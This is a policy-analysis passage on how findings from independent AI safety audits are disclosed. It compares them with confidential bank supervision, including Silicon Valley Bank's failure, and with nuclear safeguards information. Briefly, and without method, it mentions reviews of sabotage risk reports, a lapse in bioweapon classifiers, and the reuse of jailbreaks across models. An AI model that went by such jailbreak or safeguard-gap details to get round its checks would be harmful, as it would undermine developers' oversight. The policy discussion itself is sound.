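Each signatory of the White House accord has pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company can hire an auditor without publishing anything the auditor finds. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its work under the accord. How much of the first findings from those agreements the public can read will be an early indication of how open signatories will be.

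| Arrangement | Will the findings be public? |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, at Anthropic | Terms still unsettled in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes, in two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI says that reports will follow |
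| Transluce at OpenAI | Not the results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Some lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Illinois audits | No audit has taken place yet, so the level of detail is untested |
| California registry | It lists auditors and does not cover their findings |
| White House accord | Up to each company |

### Dependence, numbers and scope

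Critics say that reviewers who need a company's cooperation will go easy on it. METR's account of its four-company report partly supports them. METR admits that its need for good relationships affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

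METR's May review is the best evidence on the other side, because METR published an unfavourable verdict and Anthropic gave it more access five months later. But that verdict concerned the quality of an argument, and nobody has yet seen what happens when a reviewer's finding would delay a valuable release.

Commercial ties make the problem worse. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty would not meet.

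There are also too few reviewers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the lab's documents. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had six days on site and delegated much of their reading to AI agents they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

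A small team can still be useful if it chooses what to check. Suppose a company makes 100 claims, five of them false, and the reviewers have time to check ten. If they pick at random, they have about a 42% chance of catching at least one false claim. If the company picks the ten, the chance may be zero. Control over the scope therefore matters more for a team of six than for a team of 60.

A narrow scope is the hardest limit to notice, because a correct verdict can still give the wrong impression of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a disclosure from one of Anthropic's risk reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological and chemical weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage reports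 during those months, but its reviews did not cover help with biological weapons.

Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. It has also asked SecureBio to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report but still has only the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

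## Confidential supervisory information in banking

METR can tell the public what it thinks of an AI company it has reviewed. American bank examiners see far more of the banks they inspect than METR sees of AI companies, but federal rules bar both examiners and banks from publishing most of what an examination finds. Researchers with access to the confidential ratings that examiners give banks have studied what these rules keep from the public. After Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve released some of its files on the bank, so outsiders could compare what its examiners had known with what they had done.

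### How an examination works

Three federal agencies examine American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. State regulators often share the work. Examiners visit most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the Federal Reserve assigns permanent teams to the largest ones. Examiners can demand any record, read loan files, question managers and check the models a bank uses to predict its losses, and obstructing them is a crime.

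Examiners give each bank CAMELS scores from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall score, which isn't an average of the six. In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank got a 3 for management, a 2 for everything else and a 3 overall. The current rules direct examiners to give management "special consideration", according to Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System*.

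Examiners also list specific problems that the bank must fix. The Federal Reserve calls these "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if they are urgent. If the bank's problems are serious, regulators can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, which stays confidential, or impose a formal order, which the law generally requires them to publish. The public therefore usually learns of a problem only after regulators take formal action.

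### Who owns the findings

eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* reproduces the Federal Reserve's definition of confidential supervisory information (CSI). It covers examination reports, ratings, letters between the bank and its supervisors, and anything derived from them. If a bank's own memo mentions its rating, that part of the memo is CSI too. The definition relies on FOIA's eighth exemption, which lets agencies withhold records related to bank examinations.

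All of this information remains "the property of the Board", even when the bank holds it. The bank may show it to its directors, staff, affiliates, lawyers and auditors, and to contractors who sign a confidentiality agreement. Anyone else must show the Board's general counsel a substantial need that outweighs the need for secrecy. The OCC's rules protect similar material as "non-public OCC information", and the FDIC's protect it as "exempt records".

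Examiners who reveal the names of a bank's borrowers can go to prison for up to a year. The OCC also warns in its rule that misusing its information may break the law against converting government property, which carries up to ten years in prison. In 2016 the Federal Reserve fined Goldman Sachs $36.3 million after its staff used confidential supervisory documents in their work for bank clients.

The agencies can also resist disclosure in court. Judges recognise a bank examination privilege, which belongs to the agency and protects its opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. A judge can override the privilege if a litigant has a strong enough need. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, a banker who receives a subpoena for CSI must tell the Board and decline to disclose the information unless the Board agrees or a federal court orders disclosure after the Board has had a chance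 to object.

Banks listed on a stock exchange must still tell investors material facts, so they disclose the underlying problem and leave out the examiner's opinion of it. If examiners criticise a bank's property loans, for example, the bank can't say so, but it must report its losses on those loans and describe the risk. The rule allows this because it doesn't cover documents that a bank prepares for its own business and that contain no CSI. Investors may therefore learn that the loans are doing badly but not that examiners think the managers are incompetent.

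### Do the two justifications hold up?

Regulators argue that secrecy lets banks speak more freely to examiners, and that publishing a bad rating could start a run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors want their money at once.

The candour argument is weaker for banks than for companies that report voluntarily, because an examiner can demand the documents. But banks have some choice over how they cooperate. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that hackers had broken into its email, which contained information on banks' finances. Bloomberg then reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had limited what they sent the agency electronically. A regulator that fails to protect information apparently gets less of it, or gets it more slowly, even when it has the legal power to demand it. According to the FDIC, the three federal agencies promised in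 2026 to tell banks about a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it.

This episode shows what happens when hackers obtain secrets, but not how banks would behave if regulators published ratings on a schedule, which American regulators have never done with CAMELS.

The evidence on bank runs is better. In 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent federal money to troubled banks, began publishing the names of its borrowers. Sriya Anbil (2018), in *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, estimated that the named banks lost about 5% to 7% more of their deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret. But the United States had no federal deposit insurance at the time. Insured depositors now have little reason to run, so the argument about runs mainly applies to banks with large uninsured deposits.

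### What examiners know that investors don't

Keeping bank ratings secret can deprive investors of information they don't already have. In *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, Robert DeYoung, Mark Flannery, William Lang and colleagues (2001) compared secret ratings of large banks with the prices of bonds issued by the banks' parent companies. These bonds are among the last debts to be repaid in a failure, so their prices should be sensitive to risk. The ratings helped to predict later bond prices, which they would not have done if investors already knew what the examiners knew. Prices took several months to reflect the examiners' information. The examiners' advantage was mostly in bad news, which managers have less reason to publicise.

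Confidential supervisory ratings don't keep their advantage over public information for long. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther found in *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998) that once a rating was more than about two quarters old, a statistical model using public accounts usually predicted failure better.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Federal and state regulators take turns examining some banks on a fixed schedule, so *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and colleagues, 2014) could compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. States with more lenient regulators had more bank failures. Depositors could not have spotted this leniency, because finding it required the confidential ratings.

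### What happened when stress tests became public

Regulators have published one kind of supervisory result, the stress test, which estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published results for each of the 19 largest bank holding companies and said that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total.

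*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short of capital, but not by how much. Share prices fell most at banks with larger shortfalls than investors had expected. There were no runs on those banks, but the government had promised to provide capital if private investors would not, so the absence of runs doesn't show that regulators could safely publish bad news without such a promise.

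Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner (2017) studied the tests from 2009 to 2015 in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. They noted that the usual method, averaging the change in share prices on the day of an announcement, can miss new information. If half the banks' shares rise by 3% and half fall by 3%, the average is zero, although investors have learned a lot. They therefore measured the size of each change, regardless of direction, and trading volume. Both were unusually high when results came out, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt. They found no sign that publication led private analysts to do less research.

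Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra's review of mostly theoretical work, *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014), describes the drawbacks of publishing the results. Banks may choose investments that do well on the test rather than safe ones. Investors may overreact because each expects the others to sell. Publication can also stop banks from insuring one another. Two banks might agree to share losses while neither knows which will have them, but once a test identifies the weaker bank, the stronger one will refuse. Officials may also learn less from market prices if traders rely on the official results.

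A published test can also be wrong. Ireland's two biggest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and Ireland needed an international rescue that November. SVB would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. The 2022 scenario assumed that interest rates would fall, so a test based on it would probably not have revealed the danger from rising rates.

### Silicon Valley Bank

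SVB served technology start-ups, and its assets grew from $56 billion in 2018 to $209 billion in 2022. It put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and tried to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

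The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 describes what its supervisors had done.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2021 | Gave the bank an overall 2, and a 1 for liquidity |
| 2 November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, including its stress tests and its plan for an emergency |
| Late 2021 | Considered a lower governance rating but decided they lacked the evidence |
| 31 May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
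| 17 August 2022 | Lowered the overall score to 3, and soon began planning a memorandum of understanding |
| 15 November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
| 1 December 2022 | Sent senior officials a memo saying that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| 10 March 2023 | Still had the memorandum in draft when the bank failed |

When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, while other banks that the Federal Reserve supervised had around 10, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. But only one of the 31 was about interest-rate risk, which caused the losses, and more than a third were about computer systems and data security. Supervisors never rated the bank's sensitivity to market risk worse than 2.

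Supervisors were slow partly because of how they worked. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence than before. A new team took over in 2021 as the bank grew and hesitated to contradict a satisfactory rating that was only a few months old. Drafting the memorandum required agreement among several offices, and some wanted to wait for the next examinations.

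The Federal Reserve Board in Washington rates how well its regional banks supervise. In 2022 it gave the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco its top rating for overseeing large banks, which by then included SVB. The Board's staff also took part in decisions about SVB, so they were partly evaluating their own work. These ratings were internal, and no outsider could challenge them.

The findings, the ratings and the draft memorandum were all secret, but the bank's accounts were public. Its annual report in February 2023 showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, when its equity was only about $16 billion. Most depositors ignored this until the bank announced its loss. Secrecy therefore hid that officials had already found the managers unfit to handle the main danger, though the danger itself was public.

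Publishing the November 2021 findings might have helped, because interest rates had barely begun to rise and depositors who left then would have forced the bank to sell its bonds at much smaller losses. Publishing the downgrade in August 2022 would have been more dangerous, because the losses were already large and a run might just have come seven months earlier. The case for publication is strongest early, when regulators are least sure of their findings.

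### Who reviews the supervisors

The Federal Reserve released its files on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) because the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality. The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* lists 25 documents, including ratings letters back to 2017 and the draft memorandum. The agency chose what to release. According to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*, the 2023 reports contained none of SVB's replies to its supervisors. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness called the release "selective and incomplete".

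Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, commissioned another review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure from Starling, a consulting firm. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports its preliminary finding that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed, but were afraid to act unless they were certain. The first review had partly blamed a change in policy after 2018, when Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks, but Starling found that the change did not cause the delays.

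Outsiders could not easily judge between these accounts because Bowman announced the findings without releasing the full report. Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned Starling's links to the official who led supervision after 2018, and said the review appeared to "rewrite history". Hill (2026), in *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*, reported that some outside experts saw the report early and that Warren wanted to know who chose them.

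Both reviews concluded that the supervisors had enough information but acted too late. Amit Seru (2026), who co-wrote the study of inconsistent regulators, blames examiners' incentives in a column that Al Bayan published in Arabic. An examiner who acts and turns out to be wrong faces angry bankers and politicians. If the examiner waits, the problem may go away, or it may surface so much later that nobody gets the blame. Publishing findings would make waiting riskier for examiners, but it would also make every mistaken warning public.

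### Reforms since 2025

Rules proposed by the FDIC in June 2026 and the OCC in August would let banks show confidential supervisory information (CSI) to affiliates, service providers and potential merger partners without asking permission each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). A company thinking of buying a bank could therefore see its examination report, but the public, including a depositor with $1 million there, could not.

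The OCC's version goes a little further. Trade associations could collect anonymised CSI and publish it in aggregate, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. The OCC would also drop its rule's warning about criminal penalties, though an agency rule can't repeal the underlying criminal law. The OCC's special protection for CSI would last 25 years, so an examination report written in 2026 could keep it until 2051.

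In May 2026 the regulators also proposed changes to CAMELS. The changes would end the special consideration for management, and a bank would generally get a 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness created "material financial risk". That score would also no longer depend on how well managers respond to examiners' recommendations.

The proposed rules might have prevented SVB's downgrade in 2022, because management was the only component rated 3. Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that regulators would miss clear signs of future problems. Supporters could reply that SVB's examiners wrote far more about computer systems than about the bonds that ruined it. Both arguments have some merit, but whether the proposal works depends on what counts as material financial risk, and banks and supervisors have complained that the proposal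 doesn't define it.

The Federal Reserve has also changed how it handles warnings. Examiners now report unresolved concerns to senior officials every month. In October, Bowman announced five regional leaders to oversee supervision and criticised the committees that had slowed decisions as a source of "plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. These changes make it clearer inside the agency who failed to act, but they don't give the public that information. This matters because senators have asked Bowman about reports that she removed or pressured examiners after bank executives complained.

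In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models behind its bank stress tests and inviting comments on the models and scenarios. Outsiders could then find mistakes, but, as Goldstein and Sapra warned, banks could also learn how to do well on the tests without becoming safer.

### Which parts AI oversight has

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that officials should supervise frontier developers much as they supervise banks, with access to private information and discretion over how to respond. AI oversight has only some of the features that make this work in banking.

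| Bank supervision | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Examiners who can demand any record | The EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models. American and British government testers depend on agreements |
| A common scale for rating every bank | None. Each developer sets its own danger thresholds |
| Findings that the bank must fix | The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk. METR and AISI can only advise |
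| Standard public accounts | California requires a report with each new frontier model but sets no common tests |
| Deposit insurance and an orderly way to close a failed bank | None. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two models |
| An independent review after a costly failure | None required by law. OpenAI invited outside investigators after the Hugging Face intrusion |

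The fear of runs is the weakest reason to apply the confidentiality of bank supervision to AI, because customers who stop using an AI model don't make it more dangerous. Better reasons are that public disclosure could expose unfixed flaws, and that confidentiality encourages developers to be candid, which matters because most government testing of AI is voluntary.

Banking and AI differ most in what companies publish. Banks publish their finances every quarter in a standard format, so confidential examinations supplement a public record. Without those quarterly reports, Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses would have been secret too. AI developers publish results from tests they choose themselves, so a serious weakness may appear only in a confidential report.

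Seru proposes a remedy for slow supervisors that an AI testing office could adopt. Software would analyse everything examiners collect and flag any serious deterioration, and an examiner who chose to wait would have to record why. Under this rule, a US official who read an alarming test result but let the release go ahead unchanged would have to record the reasons, which a congressional committee could later read.

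Banking rules also require the regulator's inspector general to investigate and report when a bank's collapse costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. The FDIC's inspector general gave notice of the Silicon Valley Bank loss on 12 May 2023. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), published on 25 September, found that the supervisors' approach had not kept up with the bank's growing risks. An AI version would need its own trigger. The cost of an incident would be a poor one, because the Hugging Face intrusion did little measurable damage but still exposed months of missed warnings.

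## Safeguards information in nuclear regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, publishes most of what its inspectors find, whereas most of what American bank examiners find stays secret. The NRC's website shows how it rates every power reactor and summarises the inspection findings behind each rating. The main exception is information about how a plant defends itself against attackers. Federal law calls the most sensitive of those details safeguards information (SGI) and forbids anyone to disclose them without authority.

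### What the category covers

Congress created the category of safeguards information (SGI) in June 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*. To count as SGI, information must specifically identify a licence holder's or applicant's detailed security measures, its procedures for tracking nuclear material, or the location of certain vital equipment. Its disclosure must also be reasonably expected to endanger the public or national security by significantly raising the chance of theft, diversion or sabotage.

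A guard's patrol route meets both conditions, but a report of a broken cooling pump does not, even if a saboteur could use it, because it reveals nothing about the plant's security measures.

The NRC's rule, in eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, adds a list that includes alarm layouts, lock combinations, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. Drawings of the security system count only if the public couldn't easily work out what they show, so a sketch of a fence that anyone can see from the road isn't safeguards information.

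Congress also limited the NRC's discretion under section 147. The NRC may apply only the minimum restrictions needed and must justify any new secrecy rule to Congress. It cannot use the section to withhold information from the responsible congressional committees, and courts can review its decisions. By contrast, California's exemption for AI incident reports applies whether or not publication would harm anyone.

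To read safeguards information (SGI), a person must need it for a recognised purpose and pass both an FBI criminal records check and a background check for trustworthiness. Some officials are exempt from the checks because of their jobs. Outsiders can also qualify, such as members of a local group that opposes a new licence and wants to see the security plan. Whoever wrote the plan or the NRC's staff decide whether the group needs it, and the official presiding over the case settles any dispute.

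Staff must lock unattended SGI in a security container and process SGI only on computers with no connection to a wider network. Posted documents must go inside two sealed envelopes, with only the inner one marked "Safeguards Information". Anyone who breaks the rules, whether or not they work for a plant, risks a civil penalty that now exceeds $300,000 per violation. A wilful breach is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the person meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

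SGI is unclassified, but NRC's *Information Security* compares its handling to that of Confidential material, the lowest level of classified information. SGI also differs from an ordinary business secret, as the table shows.

| | Classified information | Safeguards information | Business secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that secrecy prevents | Damage to national security, or help in making nuclear weapons | Theft or sabotage of nuclear material or sites | Loss of a company's commercial advantage |
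| Who can read it | People with a security clearance and a need to know | People with a need to know who pass the checks | Anyone the company chooses, and officials who receive it |
| Can the company publish it? | No | No | Yes, whenever it likes |

The last row matters most for AI. A nuclear plant owner who published the guards' instructions to reassure the neighbours would be breaking the law, but an AI developer usually breaks no disclosure rule by publishing how it protects its model weights, even if that information would help a thief.

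### The ratings anyone can read

The NRC rates plants under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000 and covers seven areas. Six concern safety, including whether backup systems would work in an accident, and the seventh is security.

Each quarter the plants send the NRC simple measurements called performance indicators. A reactor with three or fewer unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation scores Green, and one with more scores White or worse. Inspectors check the figures and grade their own findings on the same scale. Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high.

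The colours determine how the NRC responds, from routine inspections to an order to shut the plant. The NRC publishes the table that links colours to responses, so outsiders can check whether it followed its own rules. For 2025, the NRC put 90 of the 95 reactors in the best category and five in the next, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

The accuracy of public ratings depends on the inspections behind them. The NRC had considered the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio a good performer before workers found in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

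The public sees much less about security. The NRC posts whether a security finding was Green or worse, but not which worse colour it was, and it withholds the details of serious findings. Each year it also sends Congress a report in a public and a non-public version. The public version for 2025, *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, gives totals of 162 security inspections and 64 findings, 57 of them Green. That year the NRC staged 33 mock attacks to test the guards, and judged the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. It puts the details of individual findings and of the mock attacks in an enclosure that it doesn't publish.

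### How the security ratings disappeared

The NRC used to publish its security ratings along with its other ratings. When it designed the process, it considered whether the security ratings would help an attacker and decided that colours and short descriptions posed no undue risk. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC took its website down, reviewed the question again and put the ratings back, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2008), an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety. Tables for late 2002 showed a Yellow security finding at the Vermont Yankee plant.

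From May 2004 the NRC's commissioners required staff to withhold any information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to a terrorist, according to *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Borchardt, 2008), a paper by the NRC's chief staff official. Staff had previously withheld information that would give "a clear and significant benefit to a terrorist". The new test was much broader, since an attacker might find almost any fact about a plant useful. In August the commissioners ordered staff to remove the security ratings from the website.

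UCS complained that the commissioners never explained the August decision. It guessed, without direct evidence, that they feared bad publicity, because the NRC was about to resume full-scale mock attacks and guards had often lost these before 2001. Its stronger argument was that a finding describes a weakness the plant has already corrected, and that a national trend doesn't show which plant has a problem. UCS also argued that secrecy protected the worst performers, because investors reacted to poor safety ratings but could no longer see poor security ratings.

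The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, thought the NRC had already found a reasonable balance. Members of the public told the NRC that they had to rely on the news media and rumours to learn about security at their local plant.

News coverage helped expose a security failure at a nuclear plant in 2007. The NRC had received a tip that guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It passed the tip to the plant's owner, Exelon, which found no evidence. Months later a television station broadcast a guard's video of his colleagues asleep, and the NRC sent inspectors.

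The NRC then asked every plant the same five questions about whether its guards stayed alert. UCS found that Exelon's answers were entirely public, while the Tennessee Valley Authority, another plant owner, had kept even its cover letter secret. At least one of the two owners had misjudged what was sensitive.

The NRC restored some of the information in stages. In April 2006 it agreed to publish more about security inspections, according to EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* (2006). In 2008 Borchardt's staff recommended going further, provided the NRC released nothing that disclosed a vulnerability, helped someone plan an attack, or concerned a problem the plant hadn't yet dealt with. From 1 July 2012, NRC assessments of plants again counted security alongside safety. But the public still gets less detail than it did in 2002.

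UCS had also proposed a temporary panel of outsiders, including a journalist, a state official and someone from a public interest group, with clearance to read the secret reports. The panel would have compared the secret reports with the published ones and told the public whether the NRC was withholding too much. METR did much the same for Anthropic's redactions in 2025.

### Fewer inspections in 2026

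The NRC now collects less of the information it publishes. In March it approved changes that cut direct inspection hours by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Since 18 May, inspectors no longer report every failure to meet a standard as a finding, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). By 2028 plants will run their own mock attacks while the NRC watches, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

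The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the changes reflect the industry's good safety record. He may be right, but they will make the ratings harder to interpret. Security findings had already fallen by 48% in 2025. The NRC attributed this largely to fewer findings in several areas, such as cybersecurity and access control, but also to its shift to a different style of inspection. It also completed 18 fewer inspections than in 2024 because a lapse in federal funding had paused them. If findings fall again next year, outsiders won't be able to tell how much of the drop is due to improvements at the plants and how much to reduced inspection.

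In June the NRC also proposed to relax the handling of SGI. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would let staff view SGI on networked computers with approved protections. The NRC said the current rules treat SGI too much like classified information. UCS objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the wider package, which also loosens requirements for guards, would leave plants more open to attack.

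A reporting law may produce no reports because the events are being reported under other procedures. The NRC has a special rule requiring nuclear plants to report certain cyber events, but no plant has ever filed a report under it. Plants have instead used the older procedures for safety and security events, so the NRC proposes to abolish the special rule.

### The industry's private inspectors

American nuclear companies also inspect one another in confidence through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The companies also acted out of self-interest, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

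INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many from other companies, to evaluate each plant about every two years. It rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the report to the company. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer has taken the ratings into account when setting premiums. The public sees neither the reports nor the ratings. NRC inspectors can read the reports, and the NRC has often mentioned these reviews in its public inspection reports without revealing what INPO found.

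Joseph Rees studied this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and thought it had made plants much safer. His account of Peach Bottom also shows its limits, because INPO's private criticism there had little effect until the regulator publicly closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years before the NRC shut it in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then took his criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and its president left early in 1988.

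The Frontier Model Forum is AI's nearest equivalent to INPO, but its information-sharing agreement doesn't provide for on-site inspections and ratings of members. A bad private rating would also be less of a threat to an AI developer, because no American regulator can shut a developer down for poor safety the way the NRC can shut down a plant.

### Reports that companies volunteer

INPO gave the NRC its reports on significant events at plants on condition that the NRC kept them private. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, requested them under FOIA. The NRC refused, and the group sued. The case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, lasted until 1992, when the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four.

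The court set different rules for volunteered and compelled information under Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information. If a company was required to submit information, the agency could withhold it only on evidence that disclosure would cause harm, such as substantial competitive damage to the company. If the company volunteered it, the agency could withhold anything the company wouldn't customarily make public.

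Critics pointed out that an agency and an industry could keep information from the public by agreeing to make reports voluntary when the agency had the power to demand them. The majority replied that FOIA doesn't require agencies to use their powers in the way that would inform the public most. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, objecting that courts could no longer check whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

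In 2019, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* ended the competitive harm test and extended something close to the lenient rule to everyone. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. Shops in the programme had to accept government payment records. The Supreme Court ruled against the newspaper six to three, but it didn't decide whether Exemption 4 protects information only if the government has promised to keep it private.

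The ruling weakens one argument for keeping AI reporting voluntary. Before 2019, a developer could reasonably argue that its reports would be better protected from FOIA disclosure if it submitted them voluntarily. Mandatory reports now get about the same protection, provided the agency promises confidentiality.

### Applying the rule to an AI test

If a developer voluntarily gives the Commerce Department's testing centre the results of its hacking tests on a new model and a journalist requests them, the results are probably commercial because they concern a product the company plans to sell. In an earlier round of the *Critical Mass* case, the court treated even INPO's safety reports as commercial because releasing them could affect the plants' business.

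The next issue is whether the developer actually keeps the results private. An unpublished score would probably stay secret, but the centre would have to release one that also appears in the developer's system card, because it is already public.

Exemption 4 is harder to apply to the centre's own tests of the model, because it covers information that an agency obtains from a person or company, and the centre would have produced these results itself. The centre could still remove passages that reveal the developer's secrets. If the testing took place under a cooperative research agreement, a separate federal law would also let the centre withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years.

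Since 2016 an agency withholding information must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the company's commercial or financial ones. An alarming safety score could easily drive away a developer's customers, so this test would often favour withholding the results that customers most want to see.

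Section 147 protects information based on whether its disclosure would help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage the site, regardless of whether it would embarrass the plant's owner or cost it money. A similar law for AI could therefore protect dangerous details without protecting information that would only harm a developer's reputation or finances. Congress would also have to stop developers from claiming the information left public by the new law as business secrets under Exemption 4.

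### Where the line would fall for an AI model

Stelling and colleagues drew on nuclear regulation in developing criteria for judging AI safety frameworks, but those criteria concern how a company manages risk and don't specify what it should keep secret.

The NRC can keep security information secret and still publish safety information because the two mostly concern different things. For example, the guards' schedule doesn't show whether the emergency cooling works, so the NRC can withhold the schedule and publish reports on the cooling.

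Information about how model weights are protected is the closest match in AI to safeguards information. A document that shows who can reach the weights, where the alarms are and how quickly staff would respond is much like a nuclear plant's security plan. The public doesn't need those details if an independent inspector publishes a rating. The rating would have to use a common scale, because a Green rating that a company gave itself would not reassure the public.

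Flaws in an AI model's safeguards also fit the comparison with SGI fairly well. The NRC treats an uncorrected weakness in a plant's defences as SGI. Once the plant has fixed it, the NRC can consider releasing the information, taking into account whether other plants have similar systems. The same check would make sense for jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on a rival's model.

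Nuclear-style rules for safeguards information fit dangerous AI capabilities poorly, because the safety finding is often itself the sensitive information. If an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, the public has a strong interest in knowing it exists, but disclosure would also alert thieves that its weights are worth stealing. Thieves learn less from the disclosure once the model is on sale, because anyone can try it, though the model's safeguards may hide some of its abilities.

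Biology test results are easier to divide into public and restricted parts than hacking test results. Suppose a model gives useful help with four of the six steps in making a pathogen. The public could learn that the model scored four out of six and crossed the developer's danger threshold. Naming the four steps would tell a terrorist which parts of the work to give the model and which require a human expert. Publishing the model's answers would be even worse, so both the names of the steps and the answers belong in a restricted category. Hacking results are harder to divide because defenders need some technical detail to prepare, and attackers can use much of the same detail.

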